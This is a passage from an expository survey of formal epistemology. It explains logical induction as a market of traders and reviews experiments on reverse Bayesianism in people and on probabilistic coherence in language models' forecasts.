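In this framework, a world assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence in the language. A world is plausible on day n if it respects the meanings of "not", "and" and "or" and makes every sentence proved by then true. Many plausible worlds are mathematically impossible, but no theorem proved so far excludes them. The set of plausible worlds shrinks as the list of theorems grows, like in Pettigrew's account of logical learning.

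Logical induction treats credences as prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a credence of 0.3 means that anyone can buy or sell shares at 30 cents. On any one day, the program gives a price above 0 to only finitely many sentences, but it does so for more of them as time passes.

A trader is another program that decides each day how many shares to buy or sell, based on all the prices so far. It must write its instructions for day n in a number of steps polynomial in n, such as n² or 5n³. This time limit prevents it from working out the answers to very hard questions. The number of shares it trades must also vary continuously with the prices. One simple trader trades a number of shares equal to the difference between the prices of A and "not-not-A". If the prices are 0.40 and 0.55, it buys 0.15 shares of A and sells 0.15 shares of "not-not-A".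 The payoffs cancel out in every plausible world, so it keeps a profit of 0.15 × $0.15, or 2.25 cents.

We calculate a trader's net worth on each day at every world that is plausible on that day. The trader exploits the prices if these values never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit. Suppose "1 + 1 = 2" costs 50 cents every day and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day 10, the trader's largest possible loss is $4.50, on day 9. From day 10 on, every share is worth $1 at all plausible worlds, so the trader's net worth is $5 on day 10 and rises by 50 cents each day after that.

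A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove or refute. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but settle neither A nor B. Ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents cost $5. Once the proof of "A or B" appears, the shares are together worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

A sequence of daily prices satisfies the logical induction criterion if no polynomial-time trader exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues call such a sequence a logical inductor. The criterion weakens the usual ban on Dutch books, since a bookmaker in the standard argument can use any logical fact, however hard it is to discover. The criterion also allows traders to make a bounded amount of money.

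### Setting the prices

The prices are hard to set because the traders respond to them. With a single trader, we can look for prices at which it doesn't trade. For example, if it buys 0.6 − p shares of a sentence at price p, and sells when that number is negative, it doesn't trade when the price is 0.6.

For many sentences, any set of prices can be adjusted by raising each price by the number of shares the trader would buy, lowering it by the number it would sell, and cutting the results off at 0 and 1. This adjustment is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only sentences that already cost $1 and sells only sentences that already cost nothing, so it can't gain in any world. The program searches for prices close enough to these that the trader gains at most 2^−n dollars on day n. Its total gains over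 all days stay below 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = $1.

Self-referential sentences explain why trading strategies must be continuous in prices. Suppose a sentence is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader who could buy whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell otherwise would profit at every price.

Garrabrant and colleagues then combine all the polynomial-time traders into one. The k-th trader on a list of them all joins on day k. For each whole number b, the program makes a copy of that trader that scales down its trades so as never to lose more than b dollars, and gives the copy a weight of 2^(−k−b). The weighted losses of all the copies together can't exceed

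Σ 2^−k × Σ b 2^−b = 1 × 2 = $2

If any polynomial-time trader could exploit the prices, the combined trader could too, because the other copies' losses could reduce its gains by at most $2. But the program sets its prices to keep the combined trader's gains below $1, so no polynomial-time trader exploits them.

### Far-off digits of π

Let Sₙ be the sentence "the A(n)th decimal digit of π is a 7", where A(n) is a very fast-growing function. Garrabrant and colleagues use the Ackermann function, whose first three values here are 3, 7 and 61. The fourth has more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe. Sₙ can be written down quickly, but computing the digit is infeasible for most n.

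"Logical Induction" proves that the price of each sentence approaches a limit. If a price fell below 0.4 and rose above 0.6 infinitely often, a trader could buy one share at the low price, sell it at the high one, and repeat. The trader would make at least 20 cents each time without ever holding more than one share.

The limiting prices are also coherent over the whole language. They are 1 for every theorem and 0 for every sentence the axioms refute, and they obey the addition rule for sentences that the axioms prove incompatible. If a theorem's price approached 0.9, a trader could wait for the proof and then gain about 10 cents every day. These results assume that the axioms are consistent and that the deductive process eventually excludes every world that conflicts with them, and no others.

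Coherence in the limit is a weak requirement by itself, since a reasoner could satisfy it while giving Sₙ an absurd probability until someone computed the digit. The theorems about timely learning are stronger because they apply to the probability of the n-th sentence on day n, for any list of sentences that a program can generate in polynomial time.

If every sentence on such a list is a theorem, the price of the n-th sentence on day n approaches 1, even if the proofs take vastly longer to find. Suppose a slow computer program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, and the axioms can prove this for each input, by a record of the program's run, but not for all inputs at once. If the prices of these theorems stayed below 0.9, a trader could repeatedly buy a share in one, wait for the proof and collect the profit. The trader has no deadline, so even enormous waits wouldn't prevent this.

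The same reasoning applies to logical relations. Exactly one of the ten sentences "the A(n)th digit is 0" to "the A(n)th digit is 9" is true, so the sum of their prices on day n approaches 1 as n grows, even though nobody knows which one is true. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a general version for linear relations between truth-values, as long as a program can list the relations in polynomial time.

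For the digits of π, this leaves open how to divide the total. The price of Sₙ on day n approaches 0.1 if the digits look random, meaning that for any efficient rule that selects infinitely many of these sentences, including rules that use the market's prices, 10% of the selected sentences are true in the long run. If the price stayed at 0.07, a trader would gain an average of 3 cents a share by buying. Garrabrant and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that the digits have this property. On later days, the price of each Sₙ approaches 0 or 1.

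### Calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if about 80% of the sentences to which they give credence 0.8 are true. Suppose the axioms decide every sentence in a sequence, and a logical inductor's credence in the n-th sentence on day n lies between a and b infinitely often. If the proportion of true sentences among those with credence between a and b converges, its limit is provably between a and b.

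The proportion of true sentences may never converge. Suppose one distant digit of π determines whether the first sentence is true, another determines the next 10 sentences, another the next 100, and so on. If the groups are alternately true and false, the proportion of true sentences is 9% after 11 sentences, 91% after 111, and 9% again after 1,111. A price of 0.5 is sensible for someone who can't predict the digits, but it will look badly calibrated most of the time. In such cases, the theorem guarantees only that the proportion comes arbitrarily close to the range from a to b infinitely often. The average error is certain to approach 0 if an efficient program can determine whether the earlier sentences were true before the next forecast is due.

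Calibration is different from accuracy. Someone who has credence 0.1 in every Sₙ is well calibrated if a tenth of them are true, and so is someone who knows all the digits. But the first person's average Brier penalty is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09 per sentence, while the second's is 0.

### Sentences the axioms never settle

A sentence's limiting price is above 0 unless the axioms refute it, and below 1 unless they prove it. Suppose the price of an unrefuted sentence approached 0. A trader could buy one share when the price fell below 1/2, another below 1/4, another below 1/8, and so on. It would spend less than $1 in total, while the number of shares it held would grow without bound. Since the sentence remains true at some plausible worlds, the trader's wealth at those worlds would also grow without bound.

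This result is stronger than the one from accuracy dominance, because a credence of 0 in a newly noticed possibility, such as Jan being a leftist, can be undominated. The trader loses up to $1 if the sentence is false, but exploitation requires only that its losses be bounded and its possible gains unbounded, not that it profit in every world.

The lower limit depends on how simple the sentence is. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that it is at least C × 2^−κ, where C is a positive constant and κ is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the sentence. They also show that if a program can list infinitely many additional axioms, and these are consistent with the original ones, the limiting credence that all of them are true is positive.

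However, the result conflicts with another attractive requirement, due to Gaifman, that a reasoner's credence in a general statement should approach 1 as they check all its instances. One such statement is that no proof from the axioms of Peano arithmetic ends in a contradiction. If n grows along any fixed, computable sequence, the price of "no proof of length at most n ends in a contradiction" approaches 1. But Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so the price of the general statement stays below 1 even in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues cite a proof by Will Sawin and Abram Demski that no computable method can satisfy Gaifman's requirement along with non-dogmatism and a very weak form of coherence in the limit. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) presents further results on what computable inductive logics cannot do.

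### Efficient exploitation compared with accuracy dominance

The dominance theorem compares one day's credences with every possible rival, including those nobody could compute. The logical induction criterion, which neither implies nor follows from the dominance standard, applies to an infinite history of credences and considers only what efficient traders could gain from it.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if we change its prices on finitely many days. If we set every price to 0 on day 23, for example, the credences for that day would be dominated, but a trader could take advantage of them only once. Their own program has dominated credences every day if we count its prices of 0 as credences, because each day some sentence and its negation both have a price of 0. We could treat such sentences as not yet on the agenda, but the logical induction criterion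 also allows incoherence among the others.

Conversely, someone might be certain that every digit of π not yet computed is a 3. If their other credences also match a single world that they haven't ruled out, no other credences dominate theirs by Pettigrew's standard. But a trader can buy shares in every Sₙ at a price of 0, risking nothing and gaining $1 whenever one of the digits turns out to be a 7. The criterion therefore requires people to learn from the frequencies of earlier digits, while daily coherence does not.

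Logical induction also constrains how credences change. Under some technical conditions, the price of the n-th sentence on day n approaches the logical inductor's expected price for it on a chosen later day. This resembles the reflection principles for awareness growth, except that the change in credence comes from further computation and proof.

Garrabrant and colleagues' theorems are mostly about calibration and patterns of credence, but two of them have consequences for accuracy scores. The first is coherence in the limit. The prices on any fixed, finite set of sentences approach coherent credences, so their squared distance from coherence approaches 0. By Molinari's result, that distance is the largest improvement in Brier score that any rival could guarantee. With Walsh's shrinking weights, the same holds for all the sentences in the language at once.

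This link is modest because it holds for any method that is coherent in the limit, including an earlier one of Demski's, and doesn't imply anything about how soon the improvement becomes small. Walsh's weights also give almost no importance to late sentences such as Sₙ on day n, which set logical induction apart from simpler methods.

The other link concerns logarithmic loss. Suppose the language has symbols for an endless series of observations, such as coin tosses, whose outcomes the axioms do not constrain. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the limiting credences with the universal semimeasure, an uncomputable ideal forecaster based on work by Ray Solomonoff. There is a positive constant C such that the limiting credence in any finite series of outcomes is greater than C times the forecaster's. Taking −ln of both sides shows that the total loss of the limiting credences exceeds the forecaster's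 by less than −ln C, however long the series is. If C were 1/1,000, −ln C would be about 6.9. The result is a regret bound like those for combined forecasts, but for credences that no program can compute.

Sentences about the reasoner's own credences can put accuracy and the logical induction criterion in conflict. For example, the n-th sentence in a series might say that its own price on day n is below 80 cents. That price approaches 80 cents as n grows, and efficient traders can't predict which side of 80 cents it will fall on. Infinitely often, the proportion of true sentences comes close to 0.8, and the average Brier penalty is then about 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. A reasoner with credence 0.79 in every such sentence about its own credences would make them all true, with a penalty of only 0.044 each. But the criterion rules out this more accurate policy, because a trader could buy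 every share for 79 cents and collect $1. Accuracy dominance gives no guidance here, because it assumes that credences don't affect what is true.

Joyce's complaint about betting arguments also applies to logical induction, since being open to exploitation is a financial defect. Garrabrant and colleagues defend the criterion mainly by its consequences. Of 17 features that people have wanted in a reasoner who is uncertain about logic, they build in two, computability and resistance to exploitation, and derive ten others. This is good evidence that the criterion captures something important about reasoning. It is less useful for criticizing anyone in particular, because it permits any credences over a finite number of days, so a person with a finite life can't violate it.

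### Running time, rates and vocabulary

The program is far too slow to use because it finds its prices by searching through possible sets of prices one after another. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to Solomonoff's theory, which is valuable as an ideal even though nobody can run it. They also note there is no way to direct the program towards a question someone cares about.

Even if the program were faster, there would be a limit to what we could know about its progress. Suppose a computable formula gave, for every theorem and every level below 1, a day after which the theorem's price would always be above that level. We could then decide whether any given sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while checking whether the sentence's price is below some such level after the corresponding day. For axioms as strong as those of arithmetic, no program can decide this, so no such formula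 exists. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) lists two related gaps in the theory, which has no upper bound on what a reasoner with limited computation can do and no effective estimate of how much computation a task needs. *Math for AI safety* (2026) recommends logical induction to mathematicians as one answer to the question of how to assign something like probabilities to unproved statements.

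The most important restriction for a growing agenda is that the language is fixed from the start. The program prices more sentences over time, but all of them use the original vocabulary. New proofs only remove worlds, so the set of worlds never expands.

One could include spare symbols in the language and give them meaning later by adding axioms. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's prices, conditional on a new axiom, form a logical inductor for the enlarged set of axioms. This also holds for an infinite list of new axioms if a program can produce the list efficiently. The spare symbols would act like Halpern and Piermont's shadow propositions. But someone would still have to come up with the new concept and decide which symbol stands for it.

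The program's way of finding new explanations is equally limited. As more traders join, it detects new patterns in old evidence, which partly answers the problem of old evidence. But it finds those patterns by going through every polynomial-time trader in turn, and Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that this does not explain how people invent scientific theories.

### Learning from rewards

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) presents a related theory that does not use credences in propositions. An agent faces an endless series of decisions. Each time, it chooses an option, estimates the reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis consists of a recommended option and a promised reward for each decision.

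The agent must meet two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must keep testing that hypothesis by following its advice. In those tests, the total reward must fall short of the total promised by an amount that grows without limit.

Suppose each decision is between a sure payment and a bet that pays the value of a remote binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises exactly that amount. Because the payment always matches the promise, the agent can reject this hypothesis only finitely often, and its estimates must eventually be at least as high as the sure payment. Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, testing this hypothesis will earn it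 0.5 on average, so it must eventually estimate at least 0.49. The same is true for promises of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on.

The agent's estimates must therefore approach or exceed the larger of 0.5 and the sure payment, and its average reward must match them. If the payments alternate between 0.3 and 0.6, the agent must average at least 0.55. To do so, it must bet almost every time the payment is 0.3 and take the payment almost every time it is 0.6. The agent thus comes to treat the digits as fair coin tosses, even though it never assigns credences to them.

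Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by holding an auction for each decision. Hypotheses bid by promising rewards, and none can bid more than its wealth. The highest bidder pays its bid, chooses the option and keeps the reward. To ensure that every hypothesis gets tested, the i-th receives an allowance in each round n, for example 1/(n i²). Each hypothesis's allowances add up to an unlimited amount over time, but the total allowance in round n is only about 1.64/n, so overbidding has a negligible effect on average. The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that some excess is generally unavoidable.

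The theory counts only the rewards the agent actually receives, which matters when the environment can predict its choice. In one example, the first option gives a reward of 0.5, and the second gives 1 if the agent chooses the first and 0 otherwise. Whichever option the agent chooses, the other would have given 0.5 more, so the agent can keep its regret low only by choosing at random. The two conditions require only an average reward of at least 0.5, which the agent gets by nearly always choosing the first option.

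If one of the available options always guarantees a certain payoff, and the agent can identify that option efficiently, the agent's average reward will be at least that high in the long run. This protects it from Dutch books in the limit. But the agent estimates only the reward from the option it chooses, so the theory doesn't require its credences in A and not-A to sum to 1. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified version of the theory would imply the kinds of coherence that logical inductors have.

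## Experiments on people and language models

Reverse Bayesianism is easy to test because it specifies exactly what should stay the same when a new possibility appears. Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2022) report two laboratory experiments on the rule in *Reverse Bayesianism: Revising Beliefs in Light of Unforeseen Events*. They knew of no earlier experiments on how people react to unforeseen events.

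### A second urn

In the first experiment, 344 participants in Heidelberg and Karlsruhe watched 20 draws, with replacement, from an urn of 60 balls. Each ball stood for a prize, with 24 worth 80 tokens and 36 worth 190. Participants didn't know these numbers. They estimated the probability of each prize, under a payment scheme that rewarded honest estimates. The experimenters then brought out a second urn, revealed one ball from it, and tipped its contents into the first. The second urn held 15 balls, worth 15 tokens each in some sessions and 375 in others. Participants then estimated the probabilities of all three prizes.

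A perfect surprise would have required deception, so the experiment had two versions. In one, the experimenters said that the first urn held "two and only two prizes" and didn't mention that its contents might change. In the other, they warned participants that new balls could arrive at any point.

| Group | Average fall in credence, 80 tokens | Average fall in credence, 190 tokens | Size of average change in ratio | Kept ratio exactly |
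|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning, new prize 15 | 0.101 | 0.130 | 0.007 | 23 of 75 |
| No warning, new prize 375 | 0.102 | 0.125 | 0.039 | 12 of 75 |
| Warning, new prize 15 | 0.100 | 0.136 | 0.016 | 23 of 93 |
| Warning, new prize 375 | 0.075 | 0.108 | 0.007 | 10 of 100 |

Adding the new balls lowered the true probabilities of the old prizes by 0.08 and 0.12 and left their ratio at 2 to 3. Participants lowered their estimates by similar amounts, and the average ratio of those estimates hardly changed. The main statistical test found a shift only in the last group, where 61 ratios moved in one direction and 29 in the other, mostly by very little. In all four groups, a Bayesian test favoured the hypothesis of no average change by factors of 7 to 16.

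Only 68 of the 343 participants in this comparison kept their ratio exactly the same. Most of the others raised or lowered it slightly, so the rule describes the average much better than it describes individuals.

The experiment was also an easy case for the rule. Participants knew that nobody had added or removed any balls worth 80 or 190, so the ratio between the probabilities of those prizes could not have changed. Critics of reverse Bayesianism would have kept it constant too, because they object to the rule only in cases like the surprise party, where the new idea bears on the old question. The experiment does show that people can roughly follow the rule when it clearly applies. Participants with lower scores on a reasoning test deviated no more than the others, which helps answer the worry that the rule is too demanding for ordinary reasoners.

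The two estimates did not have to sum to 100%, so participants could have left some credence for prizes they hadn't seen. Before the second urn appeared, only 10 of the 344 did so, including 6 of the 193 who had been warned. Yet the warned participants wanted about 137 tokens on average to give up a draw from the urn, compared with 110 for the others. Perhaps they allowed for unknown prizes but had no natural place to say so, because the questions mentioned only the prizes they had seen. Becker and colleagues suggest that people view the unknown with more hope than fear, though they note that people also tend to set higher selling prices for more uncertain prospects.

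### Unseen colours and unpacking

In the second experiment, at the University of Warwick, 174 participants each drew 30 marbles, with replacement, from each of four virtual urns. Every urn held 100 marbles of two, three or four colours, and participants didn't know which colours to expect. After each draw, they estimated how many marbles there were of each colour they had seen so far, and how many there were of any other colour.

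Becker and colleagues ran nine tests comparing ratios before and after a new colour, and found no significant change in any of them after correcting for the number of tests. The ratio stayed exactly the same in 498 of 1,169 comparisons. That count overstates the evidence for stable ratios, because in 320 of those cases the participant left the old estimates unchanged, and a button on the screen made it easy to re-enter them.

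Participants now reserved a good deal of credence for colours they hadn't seen. The average estimate for "any other colour" started high and fell as the draws went on, but about a third of participants still expected another colour after the last draw. The explicit question is a plausible explanation for the different results, but we can't be sure, because the two experiments differ in several ways. If it is the explanation, a catch-all can be missing from a person's stated credences merely because nobody asked about it.

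When a new colour appeared, people's estimates for that colour and for "other" added up to more than their old estimate for "other". The average ratio of this sum to the old estimate was between 1.2 and 1.5 for the second colour, between 1.5 and 2.0 for the third, and about 2.3 for the fourth. Becker and colleagues attribute much of this to unpacking, a bias in which people give a possibility more credence when it is described as a list of cases. They argue that learning from the draw should matter less as draws accumulate, but the ratio grew.

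However, De Morgan's rule for sampling unknown kinds produces a similar pattern without any bias. With θ = 1, the probability held in reserve for unseen colours is 1/(n + 1) after n draws. If the next draw reveals a new colour, that colour and the remaining reserve together get 2/(n + 2). This is 1.33 times the old reserve if the new colour appears on the second draw, 1.6 times on the fourth and 1.83 times on the eleventh. Smaller values of θ give larger increases. The experiment therefore can't easily separate unpacking from sensible learning.

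Better evidence for unpacking comes from cases where only the description changes. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) explains why different descriptions of the same event can lead to different judgements, and reports that unpacking a hypothesis raises its judged probability while unpacking the alternative lowers it. Experienced planners of searches for missing people think it more probable that the person has left the search area if they have first gone through five ways that could have happened. The effect can reverse when the listed cases seem unlikely. For example, students judge "death from a natural cause" more probable than "death from asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause".

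Unpacking is incoherent when the person knows that the list and the original description cover the same cases. But we can't tell from the fact that people raise the total whether they should have started higher or stayed where they were. A planner who had forgotten some of the five routes may have started with too little credence in "outside the area", in which case the list corrected an oversight.

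### When the old world may be gone

Participants who weren't paying attention to the ratio would also produce a result of "no change". Becker (2023), in *Elicitation of beliefs in light of decision environment changes*, registered a follow-up experiment to address this. Its 241 participants drew 40 marbles from each of three virtual urns, knowing that the mix of colours might change after a certain number of draws. Half of them also knew that any new mix would contain five equally common colours. A participant in that half who suspected a change would have good reason to abandon a ratio of 3 to 1.

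The team's published paper, *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (2025), reports that people do not systematically deviate from reverse Bayesianism when the new world retains parts of the old one. If a complete change of regime is possible, they eventually replace their old model with a very different one. This is consistent with reverse Bayesianism, which applies only when the person learns nothing else. If the mix may have changed, each later draw is also evidence about whether the old ratio still holds. The result is also consistent with Pettigrew's view that old credences can stop constraining new ones, so the experiment doesn't favour either account.

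All these surprises were prizes and colours, which people can understand at once, unlike a new theory such as special relativity. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that the surprises were simple and propose experiments with more complex events.

### What a coherence test of a language model measures

We can ask a language model for its probability of rain tomorrow, but it has no stored list of propositions and credences for us to inspect. It produces a number in response to each question, and the experimenter chooses the finite set of questions that makes up a test's agenda. Any incoherence must show up in some finite set, but nobody knows in advance which one, so a model that passes one test may fail another.

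*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) treats a model's answers to separate prompts as estimates of quantities that should belong to one probability function, without assuming that the model has such a function. If the answers don't fit together, either the model's beliefs are incoherent or the prompts failed to elicit them accurately. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) adds that it is natural to give the model a single role, such as weather forecaster, for a whole set of questions, because it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree.

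Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested 15 models on share prices. Each prompt gave 60 days of a stock's returns and asked for the probability of one event on the next day, such as a return between zero and one standard deviation. The 14 events were combinations of four ranges of returns, and they asked each question in a new session. They measured incoherence as the largest profit a bookmaker could guarantee per dollar staked. To make the whole set of answers coherent, at least one answer would have to change by at least this amount, and none would have to change by more.

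In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The last should have been 0.7833, the sum of the first two. A bookmaker who bought a third of a unit of each narrow bet and sold a third of a unit of the wide one would make about 1.1 cents per dollar staked, whatever the return turned out to be.

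The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores varied far less, from 0.197 to 0.216 per forecast. The models ranked in nearly the same order on both measures, with a correlation of 0.91. Adding joint questions about two stocks increased incoherence, and irrelevant details in the prompt could increase it tenfold.

The theory helps to explain why accuracy varied so much less. If the guaranteed profit on a set of answers is 0.002, some coherent set differs from it by at most 0.002 on each question. By Molinari's result, no correction could then guarantee an improvement in Brier score of more than 0.002² = 0.000004 per forecast. Even a profit of 0.2 implies a guaranteed improvement of at most 0.04. Further coherence would therefore have improved the more coherent models' forecasts very little, and the differences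 in accuracy among these models must have had other causes.

### Inconsistency as a warning sign

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven recent models on reasoning about something the prompt did not state. In one item, several news sources report on whether a textile plant will close. Each source is either careful or careless, and the prompt gives their track records. Potash asked each model for the probability that the plant will close, the probability that one source is careful, and the probability of closure if that source is careful or careless. The correct answers are 0.307 for closure overall, 0.258 for the source being careful, 0.114 for closure if it is careful, and 0.374 for closure if it is careless. These answers are coherent because 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

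GPT-6.1 Sol's and Claude Opus 5.5's direct answers differed from those calculated from the parts by less than two percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5 was the least coherent. Potash also asked some questions in three wordings to separate random variation from persistent inconsistency. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average discrepancy, but much more of Gemini's persisted across all three wordings, so averaging repeated answers would help GLM more.

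In every model, larger discrepancies between the direct and calculated answers went with larger errors, partly because if two answers to the same question are far apart, at least one must be far from the truth. We can't tell from the discrepancy alone which answer to change. The calculated answer was closer to the truth in only 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model, and using it slightly lowered the average error for only three of the seven.

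Earlier work had found that forcing consistency is a poor way to improve accuracy. Lukas Fluri and colleagues showed in 2023 that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often gave incompatible answers to a question and its negation. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended this to ten kinds of check, scored by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting on the answers. A model failed a check if its answers were at least as inconsistent as giving a claim a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6. On questions from prediction markets, OpenAI's o1-mini failed the negation check 58% of the time. It failed a conjunction check 24% of the time, but that check is easier to pass because credences in A and in B allow a range of credences in "A and B".

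How strongly inconsistency correlated with accuracy depended on the consistency check. For conditional probabilities, the correlation between inconsistency and Brier score was 0.92 on market questions and 0.71 on questions made from news articles. For negation, it was 0.60 on the market questions and −0.36 on the news questions. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the negation check perfectly, so a good result on that check alone is little evidence of accuracy.

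Paleka and colleagues then built a program that asked GPT-4o-mini several related questions, found the consistent answers closest to its replies by their measure, and reported the corrected answer to the original question. This made the forecasts more consistent on the checks the program used but did not reliably improve their Brier scores or results on other checks.

This is consistent with the dominance theorem, which covers the whole set of answers. Correcting credences of 0.6 in both a claim and its negation to 0.5 in each always improves the total score, but if the claim is true, the penalty for the claim alone rises from 0.16 to 0.25. A program that reports only that answer is therefore not guaranteed to do better. Neither the failure nor the correlations provide evidence for or against coherence as a norm. The correlations help people choose which forecasts to trust, but they could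 have been weak or negative in other models without affecting the theorem.

### Adding an option

*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) reports the closest test to awareness growth. The researchers studied Jev, a commercial model that takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. They gave it texts such as customers' messages to a bank, first with only the correct label and its strongest rival as options, then with a third option added. They made 299,463 calls and fixed their hypotheses in advance.

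Every kind of added option moved the odds between the original two options by more than random variation could explain. The typical shift was a factor of 1.2 to 1.7. Even a label from an unrelated subject, which received at most 0.1% of the probability, moved the odds by a factor of about 1.2. When the list grew to 255 mostly irrelevant options, the typical shift was a factor of about 2.8.

Jev's answers look more reasonable when the third option is a paraphrase of the wrong label:

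| | Correct label | Wrong label | Paraphrase of wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, before | 0.656 | 0.344 | not listed |
| Jev, after | 0.640 | 0.236 | 0.124 |
| Old ratio kept, paraphrase equal to wrong label | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Wrong label's share split evenly | 0.656 | 0.172 | 0.172 |

A paraphrase of the wrong label adds a second name for an old possibility, so the correct label should keep its probability. Jev came close to this. The odds of the correct label against the original wording of the wrong one rose from 1.9 to 2.7, as they should when two wordings share the wrong label's probability. A test that counted every change of ratio as an error would have penalized the model for this.

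Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option made the credences more stable, almost eliminating their dependence on the list. But choosing the option with the highest "yes" probability gave the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often.

*JevBench* (2026) sets out rules that such models should satisfy. For example, the probabilities of the parts of a split option should add up to the probability of the whole, and no remaining option should lose probability when another disappears. Software can enforce some of these rules. *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (2026) describes a method that handles merged options by asking about the original options and adding up the answers. This works only if the program recognizes which options the new wording combines. Software can handle many refinements, but an expansion adds an option that was not on the original list, so its probability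 requires a new judgement.

None of this tests reverse Bayesianism, because each of Jev's lists went to the model in a separate call, and no credence formed before the new option appeared carried over to the next answer. No published experiment seems to elicit a language model's credences, introduce a new hypothesis partway through the same conversation, and measure how the old credences change.

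Such an experiment would need to ask for a credence in "none of these" from the start, to show how much of the new hypothesis's credence came from it. It would also need a control conversation that repeats the questions without adding a hypothesis, since answers to the same prompt vary. Some of the new hypotheses should split an old possibility, some should add a new one, and some, like the surprise party, should be ones that ought to change the ratios between the old credences.

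Most real hypotheses probably appear in a language model's training data, so naming one may bring up an old possibility rather than introduce a new one. Fictional cases would reduce this problem, but they would still contain familiar elements. In experiments on both people and models, mentioning a hypothesis can also be evidence for it. Someone who hears a doctor mention a rare disease, for example, may reasonably conclude that the doctor suspects it. To limit this effect, experimenters could choose the new hypothesis at random and say so.

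The results would show which rule the model's answers follow. To judge whether that rule is good, we would need to score the answers, perhaps using invented cases like Potash's, where the probabilities are known. Keeping the old ratios would probably do well on cases like the urns and badly on cases like the surprise party, so our judgment of the rule would depend on which cases the experimenter included.
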